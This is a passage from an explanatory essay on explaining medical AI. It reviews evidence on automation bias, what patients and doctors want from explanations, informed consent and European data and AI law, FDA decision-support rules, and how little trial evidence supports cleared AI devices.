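But the citations may not have caused this. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had already persuaded might have read the sources more generously. The most worrying figure also comes from only 23 decisions. The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show whether removing the citations would have helped physicians resist errors.

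Other experiments make a causal effect more plausible. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which people said they trusted a language model's answers more when the answers came with citations, even random ones. They also cite a study in which heat maps led radiologists to accept AI diagnoses sooner, whether the diagnoses were right or wrong. In another study, doctors became less accurate after seeing flawed suggestions from a language model, even though they had been trained to use AI.

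### What doctors ask for and what they do

Doctors still ask for explanations, as they did at Stanford in 1981. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, though 15% were in fact medical students. 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and 64% strongly agreed. Participants rated eight kinds of explanation and a diagnosis with none, and judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each. Across all methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

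The participants found heat maps harder to understand than a diagnosis with no explanation, and thought heat maps slowed them down. They also made the most false diagnoses when using heat maps. Their favourite explanation was a box drawn around the suspicious area together with a written report, which they rated highest for understandability, completeness, speed and usefulness in practice. Even with this combination, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

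The survey covered 33 people and two diagnoses per method, too few to reliably rank the methods by how many errors they cause. But it shows that people can value an explanation highly and still accept a wrong diagnosis that comes with it. A hospital that asks its doctors which explanations they prefer would therefore have to test separately whether those explanations help them catch errors.

Measures of perceived understanding have the same weakness. Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people technical explanations, such as charts and heat maps, with and without a language model's description of them. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. Accurate descriptions could help people who can't read the charts. But if people couldn't tell a faulty model from a sound one, their trust in the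 faulty model would rise just as much.

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should stop asking language models to give users reasons for their outputs. They argue that users may accept a wrong answer even when its explanation is faithful, and that a series of logical steps can make a model look like an expert who deserves deference. Their warning applies to anyone who treats fluent reasoning as proof that an answer is right. But their recommendation goes too far as a general policy, because it would also remove facts that doctors can check, and because the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning diagnosed more accurately than those who did not.

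### Designs that might work better

The order in which doctors see information seems to matter. Xu and colleagues asked some participants to decide before seeing the AI's advice and showed others the advice from the start. When the AI was wrong, both physicians and members of the public did worse if they saw its advice first. Columbia DBMI adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. Asking doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the tool's answer would preserve an independent opinion, but it takes time, and some doctors may then cling to their first idea.

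A tool could also help doctors decide which answers to check. In the CORA study, three physicians rated the sources for 192 of the questions. By majority vote, at least one source supported CORA's answer to 154 of them. CORA was wrong on 11 of those 154 and on 13 of the other 38, so more than half of its errors were among the fifth of questions without apparent support. Doctors could concentrate on those 38 questions if they worked out the answer themselves whenever no source seemed to support CORA's.

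This would not catch the 11 errors that seemed well supported. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, warn doctors when a search found little, and require an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. They consider these designs worth testing but have not yet shown that the designs work.

A tool can direct doctors' attention by stating its uncertainty, without giving any reasons. Suppose the tool that is right for 900 of 1,000 patients marks 200 cases as uncertain, and is right in 66% of these and 96% of the other 800. If doctors accept its advice in the 800 cases, 768 of those patients get a correct diagnosis. If doctors diagnose the 200 uncertain cases themselves with 80% accuracy, another 160 patients do. The total is 928 correct diagnoses, compared with 900 for the tool alone and 875 in the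 first example.

The plan works only if the tool's confidence matches how often it is right, and if doctors are right on more than 66% of the uncertain cases. They may not be, because cases that are hard for the tool may also be hard for doctors. The 32 errors the tool makes with confidence would also go uncaught. The physicians studied by Xu and colleagues did best with a plain prediction and a confidence figure. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not test the prediction without the figure.

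Researchers can test whether doctors use an explanation's content by comparing real explanations with fake ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test of a tool that recommends insulin doses. Without telling the physicians, the researchers shuffled the factors listed for each dose, so that the wrong facts about the patient appeared as the reasons for it. If doctors follow the advice just as readily with a shuffled explanation, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

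Another useful trial would recreate the case of the patient who had taken paracetamol. The tool would be sound, but its estimate for this patient would depend on a normal temperature that the doctor knew to be misleading. Half the doctors would see how much the temperature had affected the estimate, and the researchers would record how many in each group discounted it. This may be a fairer test of explanations than Jabbour and colleagues' test, in which clinicians had to work out from a heat map that the model itself was faulty. The doctors in this trial would only have to recognise one misleading fact about a patient.

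## What patients want to know and what consent requires

Even if explanations do little to help doctors catch errors, patients might still need them. Watson and colleagues doubt that patients can trust, or consent to, advice whose reasons nobody knows. Surveys and experiments can test whether patients trust such advice, but whether they can consent to it depends on what a doctor must tell them, which is a matter of ethics and law.

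### Thirty-six jurors and three systems

In February 2019, researchers brought together 18 people in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry for five days each. As van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, these citizens' juries broadly resembled the English population. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed the evidence in small groups and voted anonymously. In each of four scenarios, they chose between three automated systems:

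- **System A** was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions.
- **System B** was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, which showed which factors mattered but not how.
- **System C** was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
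| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought that job applicants and offenders could use an explanation to improve their prospects, but they saw less use for one in medicine. One said of the kidney scenario, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Another noted that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors made the diagnosis.

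In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 jurors said it was fairly or very important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three chose a system that provided one. At least ten jurors therefore valued an explanation but chose a more accurate system without one. At least five did the same in the stroke scenario.

The remark about the lottery reflects the winner's point of view. A patient who doesn't get the kidney has more reason to ask why, as in the case of the livers, and one juror feared that the data would favour people who were already healthier. Even so, jurors chose System C by a wider margin for kidneys than for strokes.

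The juries deliberated thoroughly, but they were small, and their set-up may have favoured accuracy. The witnesses in the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, whereas those in the other scenarios came from organisations that would use the systems. The jurors also had to assume that the explainable system performed worse than an expert and the unexplained one performed better. Caruana and Rudin would dispute that trade-off for many medical tasks, and van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes just as accurate.

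### How much accuracy people would give up

Larger studies have also found that people value explanations but put accuracy first. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, 261 Americans rated how important it was for AI systems with accuracies from 60% to 90% to be explainable. The average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy.

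In another study, 1,344 Americans used a slider to choose a point between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. Yet when other participants rated explainability by itself, they considered it more important at high stakes. Both findings can hold because serious consequences make people want to check a decision and also make each mistake more harmful.

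The lean towards accuracy was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and answers varied widely. Only one of the five uses, the allocation of vaccines, was medical. Nussberger and colleagues also note that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it sound more important.

By contrast, most hospital patients who answered a question in a 2023 survey preferred a comprehensible AI to a more accurate one. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. The question asked them to choose between an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose decision path was clearly comprehensible and one with "a higher accuracy" whose path was not. Of those who answered, 70.2% chose the comprehensible AI.

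This is strong evidence that many patients want to understand how an AI reaches a diagnosis, though the hospitals surveyed whoever was available and willing, not a representative sample. It is weaker evidence that they would accept many more errors in return. The question gave no figures, so patients could reasonably have assumed that both systems were good and differed little. The jurors, by contrast, chose between a system worse than an expert and one better than an expert. Someone could consistently prefer 94% accuracy with reasons to 95% without, but still prefer 95% without reasons to 80% with them. None of these studies measured how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation.

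*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* contrasts the juries with a survey of dermatology patients, who chose between systems that differed in several ways at once. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of the weight in their choices and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. These weights depend on how much each feature varied between the options, so a wider range of accuracy could have reversed the order. More tellingly, 41.6% said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decisions. Even a very accurate tool might do these patients no good if it were unexplained, because they would refuse to use it.

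### Other grounds for trust

Patients may also base their trust on something other than an explanation. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI was diagnosing a rash. Each respondent compared six pairs of clinic visits with randomly varied features. The figures show how much each feature raised the chance that respondents chose a visit:

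| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | 11.1 |
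| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Ratings of trust followed much the same pattern. People who learned nothing about the AI's reasons still trusted some tools more than others, based on the kind of evidence London recommends. Bracic and colleagues did not include explanations among the features, so the study can't show whether an explanation would have mattered more than a clinician's presence or FDA approval. But it is evidence against the claim that patients have no basis for trust without an explanation.

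The respondents read that the AI was better than a specialist and had no reason to doubt this. A real patient has to trust whoever reports how the AI performed in tests, which may be one reason people want a doctor involved. In the survey by Busch and colleagues, 72.9% preferred that AI and physicians diagnose together, with physicians making the final decision, even if both were equally accurate. Only 4.4% wanted AI to diagnose alone, and 6.6% wanted physicians to diagnose without AI.

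*Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar emphasis in 6,514 posts from medical communities on Reddit. Human oversight came up in 31.6% of the posts and the explainability of decisions in 8.6%. Many of the communities are for health workers and students, so the posts are only a rough guide to what patients think.

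### Telling patients that AI was used

A patient may want to know that a program was used in a decision without wanting to know how the program works. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* describes focus groups and a survey with 42 participants. In the survey, 28 considered it important to help decide whether their care would include AI, and 31 wanted a provider to explain how an AI result was used to make a decision. Some were happy to leave the choice to their care team but still wanted the team to tell them about it.

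Telling patients that AI is involved can deter them from seeking care. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* cites a randomised experiment by Chen and Cui in which 1,762 American adults trusted a physician less, and were less inclined to seek care, if the description mentioned that the physician used AI. In an earlier experiment by Longoni and colleagues, 40% of participants signed up for a free stress diagnosis by a human clinician, but only 26% signed up for one by a computer, although the stated accuracy was the same.

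If a fact would change what many patients choose, that is usually a reason to tell them, though doctors might take these results as a reason to keep quiet about a good tool. A doctor who worries that the patient will react unreasonably can mention the tool's accuracy at the same time.

### What consent asks of a doctor

A patient gives informed consent to a procedure if they have the information needed to decide and understand it. The AMA's code of medical ethics lists what physicians should disclose: the diagnosis, when known; the nature and purpose of the recommended procedure; and the burdens, risks and expected benefits of every option, including doing nothing. To explain the purpose, the doctor has to give some grounds for the recommendation.

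Doctors can't mention every risk, so courts have had to decide which ones they must disclose. The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2015. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which made it more likely that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor put that risk at 9–10% but did not warn her. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that the particular patient would.

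Under this standard, a doctor has to disclose what matters to the patient's choice. How a test or drug works often doesn't affect that choice. Many patients consent to a brain scan without knowing how a magnetic field produces a picture. Blackman and Veerapen describe the dispute about consent to medical AI in similar terms. One side thinks patients must understand the process behind the advice, and the other thinks they must understand the advice's potential benefits and harms.

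Amann and colleagues use the brain scan to argue for the first position. They say patients don't need every detail of magnetic resonance imaging, but their doctor must explain its core principles and especially its risks. They think doctors can't do the same for an opaque AI system. Yet the minimum they want a doctor to explain is what information the system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A doctor can explain all of this about an opaque system, and can also say how often it was wrong in tests.

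Whether a doctor must disclose the use of AI at all is less clear. In 2020 Amann and colleagues cited the legal scholar Glenn Cohen's view that American law had no clear-cut answer. The experiments on trust suggest that many people would consider the use of AI significant, which is close to the test in *Montgomery*. But if a doctor consulted a program and then checked its output, a court might see the program as no different from a textbook.

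### A biopsy on a black box's advice

Suppose a scan shows a small lump in the lung of a patient named Helen. Her doctor would normally repeat the scan in three months, but a program recommends a biopsy. Its developers tested it on 2,000 patients with similar lumps, of whom 100 had cancer. It flagged 90 of those 100 and 190 of the 1,900 others. Nobody can say what it responds to. With these invented numbers, the doctor can tell Helen a good deal:

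| What Helen may want to know | What her doctor can tell her |
|---|---|
| Her chance of cancer | About one in three, since 90 of the 280 flagged patients had it |
| How much the program's result matters | Before the flag, her chance was one in 20; without a flag, it would have been about one in 170 |
| The risk of the biopsy | Six in 100 patients have a collapsed lung that needs treatment |
| The alternative | Another scan in three months, during which a cancer could grow |
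| Whose advice it is | The program's; the doctor saw nothing alarming in the scan |
| Why the program flagged her scan | Unknown |

The first four rows contain most of what Helen needs to make her decision. The doctor could not fill in the first two without proper tests, so not knowing a tool's accuracy is worse for consent than not knowing its reasoning.

The last row can still matter. Suppose Helen has a scar on her lung from tuberculosis, and few of the patients in the test had one. If the program mistook the scar for a sign of cancer, her chance of cancer is lower than one in three, and she might prefer to wait. The doctor can't tell her whether this happened, but can explain that it might have, that the one-in-three figure comes from patients mostly without such scars, and that a second radiologist could look at the scan. Helen would then know about a risk that bears on her choice, though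 not how large it is.

The doctor should not guess at the program's reason. If the edge of the lump looks irregular, the doctor can mention it as a personal observation but not as the program's reason. Nor can the doctor present a heat map as the reason if nobody has shown that it reflects what the program relied on. Helen could give valid consent after hearing that the reason is unknown, but a false reason might lead her to agree to a biopsy she would otherwise have refused.

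It also helps that a biopsy checks the program's advice. A pathologist will examine the tissue, and the result will not depend on why the program flagged the scan. If the program had recommended removing part of her lung straight away, an error could cause permanent harm before anyone discovered it, so the doctor would have a strong reason to seek independent confirmation before asking for her consent.

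Watson and colleagues are therefore too doubtful about consent. Helen can consent if she knows the tool's accuracy, her options and what nobody knows about the advice. An explanation would improve her decision if it revealed whether the scar had affected the advice.

### The dispute over Europe's data protection law

In the European Union, some people have a legal right to an explanation, whether or not informed consent requires one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only in certain circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. When the decision is based on consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

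Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation, but Recital 71, in the regulation's nonbinding introductory text, does. Van der Veer and colleagues note that lawmakers removed the right from the binding articles during drafting. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman nevertheless described the regulation as creating a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it gave people only a right to general information about how a system works. Other scholars pointed to Article 15, under which people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

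The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled this dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her uncreditworthy. The information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her indicated that her credit was very good. The Court ruled that Article 15 gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated assessment works and of its result, because they can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

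The explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" matters because, in the customer's case, what the firm told her did not fit the decision. An unfaithful explanation would presumably fail this test. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step would also fail, because few people could understand it. The Court suggests in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A hospital could often do this for a black box by changing an entry in the patient's data and running the model again, though not easily for an image such as Helen's scan.

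The ruling does not cover most medical advice, because a doctor who considers a program's output along with other information is not making a solely automated decision. Blackman and Veerapen argue that many arguments for explainability confuse using unexplained AI with automated decision-making, a distinction that determines whether the ruling applies.

A doctor's signature might not always be enough to avoid the rule, though. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. By analogy, a patient might claim an explanation from a hospital whose staff approve nearly everything a program recommends. The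 ruling concerned contracts, so it is uncertain whether courts would extend it to treatment. The regulation is stricter for health data, allowing solely automated decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and with safeguards in both cases.

### Article 86 and decisions made by people

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a right to explanation that also covers decisions made by people. Under *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person can ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's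 published version of *Article 86* still contains this right as of 27 July 2026.

Article 86 applies only to systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, medical devices are classed as high-risk under Annex I instead, if an outside body has to assess them. Helen's program would probably be high-risk for that reason but fall outside Article 86.

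Annex III covers some medical uses, including programs that prioritise patients in emergency care. It also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services and systems that insurers use to price health insurance. The emergency care programs may also be medical devices, according to draft guidelines described in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?*, found nothing in the Act to suggest that only one set of rules would then apply, though it noted that some disagree.

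| Situation | GDPR right to explanation | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor considers a diagnostic program's output and decides | Probably not | Usually not |
| Staff approve almost everything the program recommends | Possibly | Usually not |
| A program alone makes a decision with serious effects | Yes | Only if the use is in Annex III |
| A nurse uses a program to prioritise emergency patients | Probably not, if the nurse really decides | Probably, if the patient considers the decision harmful |

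Even where Article 86 applies, a hospital might not have to explain the program's internal reasoning. It might tell a patient who waited too long that the program had rated the case as less urgent, that a nurse had agreed, and that both had relied on a normal pulse and blood pressure. The hospital could confirm the nurse's reasons by asking, but to say that the program had relied on those readings, it would need a way to find out what the rating was based on.

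## What regulators ask for and how often proof of benefit exists

A right to an explanation helps patients only after a decision has affected them. Regulators act earlier, when they decide what developers must show before selling a tool. In the United States, developers of some decision support software can avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they let doctors see the basis for the software's recommendations.

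### Four conditions for avoiding review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on this exclusion, gives four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
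2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that explains its recommendations is still a device if it fails another criterion. The skin cancer network analyses images, so it would be a device even if it explained every diagnosis. Software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a device, because FDA treats those readings as a pattern, although it counts a single blood sugar result as medical information. Software that advises patients directly is a device too.

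FDA's device rules could apply to the antibiotic program that the AMA's council imagined, depending on what the program shows the doctor. FDA describes software that suggests an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if doctors can review the basis for the suggestion and the software meets the other criteria. The version of the council's program that returned only "treat" or "do not treat" would give a doctor nothing to review, so the device rules would apply to it.

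FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the changes incremental. The most useful change for developers concerns software that makes a single recommendation. The 2022 version classified such software as a device. To avoid that classification, developers had to offer a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate. FDA still reads the law that way, but it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is appropriate. Another law firm, Covington, points out that FDA has not explained how developers should decide whether only one option is appropriate.

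FDA also changed its reason for regulating software that supports urgent decisions. It now argues that a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias. FDA therefore treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a medical device, no matter how much information the software gives about the basis for the alarm.

### What counts as a basis

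To meet the requirement for independent review, FDA recommends that developers tell doctors:

- what the software is for, and which professionals and patients it is meant for;
- what data it needs, how to obtain them and why they matter;
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies;
- which facts about this patient bear on the recommendation, and whether anything in the record is missing or unexpected.

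In two of FDA's examples, whether a program counts as a device depends on what it discloses. One program ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks depression treatments, both by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer program is not a device because it gives doctors the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the basis of the ranking. The depression program is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies.

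FDA describes a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram report. Its developers disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and they summarise its performance. FDA still classes the program as a device because doctors can't tell exactly what information it uses, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

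FDA thus asks for much of what London wants doctors to know, such as the results of clinical studies. It also asks for something close to a justification in Swartout's sense, such as how the patient's details match a treatment guideline, but not for the model's calculations. A developer might therefore try to qualify with a black box and a post hoc list of key variables. FDA suggests usability tests in some cases, but it does not ask developers to show that the listed variables drove the output, so an unfaithful list might pass.

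Oddly, a developer may sell software without FDA ever checking its accuracy if the software shows the basis for its recommendations, but must go through FDA if it can't. The AMA normally wants both an explanation and safety data.

The exclusion relies on doctors to check the software. If the FDA did not consider the decision to admit a patient urgent, Caruana's readable pneumonia model might escape review with the asthma rule still in it. Some doctors would notice the rule. But in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps that showed a model's fault gave clinicians little help, so showing doctors the basis for a prediction is a weak substitute for testing the model.

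### Europe's postponed duties

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for a hospital to interpret their output and use it properly. This transparency does not earn developers an exemption. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and describe known circumstances in which it could endanger health. Developers must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so the Act does not ban black boxes.

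Article 14 requires developers to design each high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties mainly equip the hospital and its staff, unlike Article 86, which gives rights to patients.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In the meantime, the EU's medical device rules require a clinical evaluation. The AI Act requires developers to declare and maintain an appropriate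 level of accuracy, but not to run a trial to show that patients benefit.

### What American clearance proves

FDA review does not necessarily require much proof for a black-box model. Developers can take one of three main routes, and Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted how many of the 1,614 AI authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026 came through each.

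| Route | Devices it is for | Authorisations |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those substantially equivalent to a device already on the market | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices, whose developers must supply evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 (1.3%) |

FDA's 510(k) route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device. A developer can compare the device with an older one, which may itself have been compared with a still older one. Small losses can add up along such a chain. If FDA accepted each new device as equivalent even though its detection rate for cancer was two percentage points lower than its predecessor's, the fifth successor's rate would be ten points lower than the original's.

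The De Novo route requires more than the 510(k) route, but once a device has been granted De Novo, later devices can be cleared through 510(k) by comparison with it. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants created categories in which FDA later cleared a total of 181 devices this way.

### Counting the trials

Three recent audits looked for clinical evidence behind AI devices on the American market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) and *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries that FDA publishes when it authorises a device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) searched for registered trials and published results.

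| Audit | Devices | Evidence of any study | Randomised trial | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | 368 stated a study design (53.3%) | 6 (0.9%) | 3 (0.4%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | 505 reported a clinical study (55.9%) | 12 (1.3%) | Not counted |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | 34 had a registered trial (2.5%) | Not counted | 3 (0.2%) |

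About half of the devices had some clinical testing, but London would consider much of it only a first step. Windecker and colleagues found that 193 of the 505 clinical studies looked back at existing data and only 53 followed patients forward, including the 12 randomised trials. The summaries did not give the design of the other 259. For 218 devices, nearly a quarter of the total, the summary explicitly stated that nobody had done a clinical study.

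Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of the 34 registered trials measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. In 28, the main measure was accuracy or a similar substitute for such outcomes, and the other three measured matters such as efficiency. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials.

These counts probably miss some evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed trials that began after clearance. They also could not see manufacturers' unpublished studies. But even if they missed nine of every ten devices tested on patient outcomes, the true share would be only about 2%.

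Not every device needs a large trial. Alshahrani found that about a quarter of the authorisations were for imaging systems, such as ultrasound machines and scanners with AI functions. If software only removes noise from a scan, it may be enough to show that the pictures are clearer and no less accurate. The lack of trials is more worrying for software that diagnoses patients or recommends treatment.

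Poorly tested devices may also cause more problems later, though the evidence is weak. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of this gap may have other causes, since 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware were recalled, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. After accounting for such differences, they estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but the margins of error overlapped widely. Manufacturers also recall devices for reasons unrelated to a model's predictions, such as low battery life in one case that Lin and colleagues list.

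London's case for relying on tested accuracy is therefore of little help to a hospital considering one of these devices today, because most of them have no publicly reported prospective trial, let alone one that measured patients' health.

### A sepsis alarm that hundreds of hospitals trusted

Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before it had been independently tested. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared its alerts with what happened during 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

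The figures that the AMA's council cited from this test mean that about 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model caught 23 of them and missed 47. About 157 of its 180 alerts were false, so a nurse who responded to every alert would have found sepsis about one time in eight.

Epic's sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which people can read if they have the weights. It was opaque to hospitals mainly because Epic kept it secret. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, gave less weight to doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

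The antibiotic orders had made the model look more useful than it was, because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. An alert that depends on the order may be correct but too late to help. Wong and colleagues could show that the model performed badly without knowing how it worked, but seeing its variables would have helped explain why. In this case, openness would have complemented testing, but hospitals adopted the model without either.

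### What the Swedish trial proved

A large Swedish trial shows how a tool's benefit can be proved without explaining each prediction. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images but didn't explain why it marked them.

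Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet*. The groups were almost equal in size, so the numbers of cancers can be compared directly:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. In interim results, it had also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

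Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter because radiologists may have missed them or they may be growing fast. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not make this rate much worse, and they succeeded, but they did not show that AI lowered it.

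The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit to patients. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, when they could be harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. It will take longer to learn whether earlier detection saved lives.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence than most cleared devices have. The trial tested radiologists and software together, so the results already include the effects of any good advice the radiologists ignored and any bad advice they accepted. The researchers did not have to explain why a particular mammogram scored 10. A clinic can rely on the results if it screens similar women in the same way, but not if it lets the software clear mammograms without a radiologist, which the trial did not test.

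### Less supervision as the record grows

Large trials are slow, and developers may replace the software before the results arrive. FDA is considering another approach for generative AI, which produces text or other content and can face an almost unlimited range of questions. In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency asks whether it should evaluate such devices somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors.

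Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that advises device makers, describes testing in stages. A device would first undergo standardised tests of its medical knowledge, safety and ability to recognise when to defer to a clinician. Its developers would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by running the device on old cases, letting it work alongside staff who can't see its output, having actors play patients, or asking clinicians to judge its answers to real cases. The riskiest uses might need a study that follows real patients.

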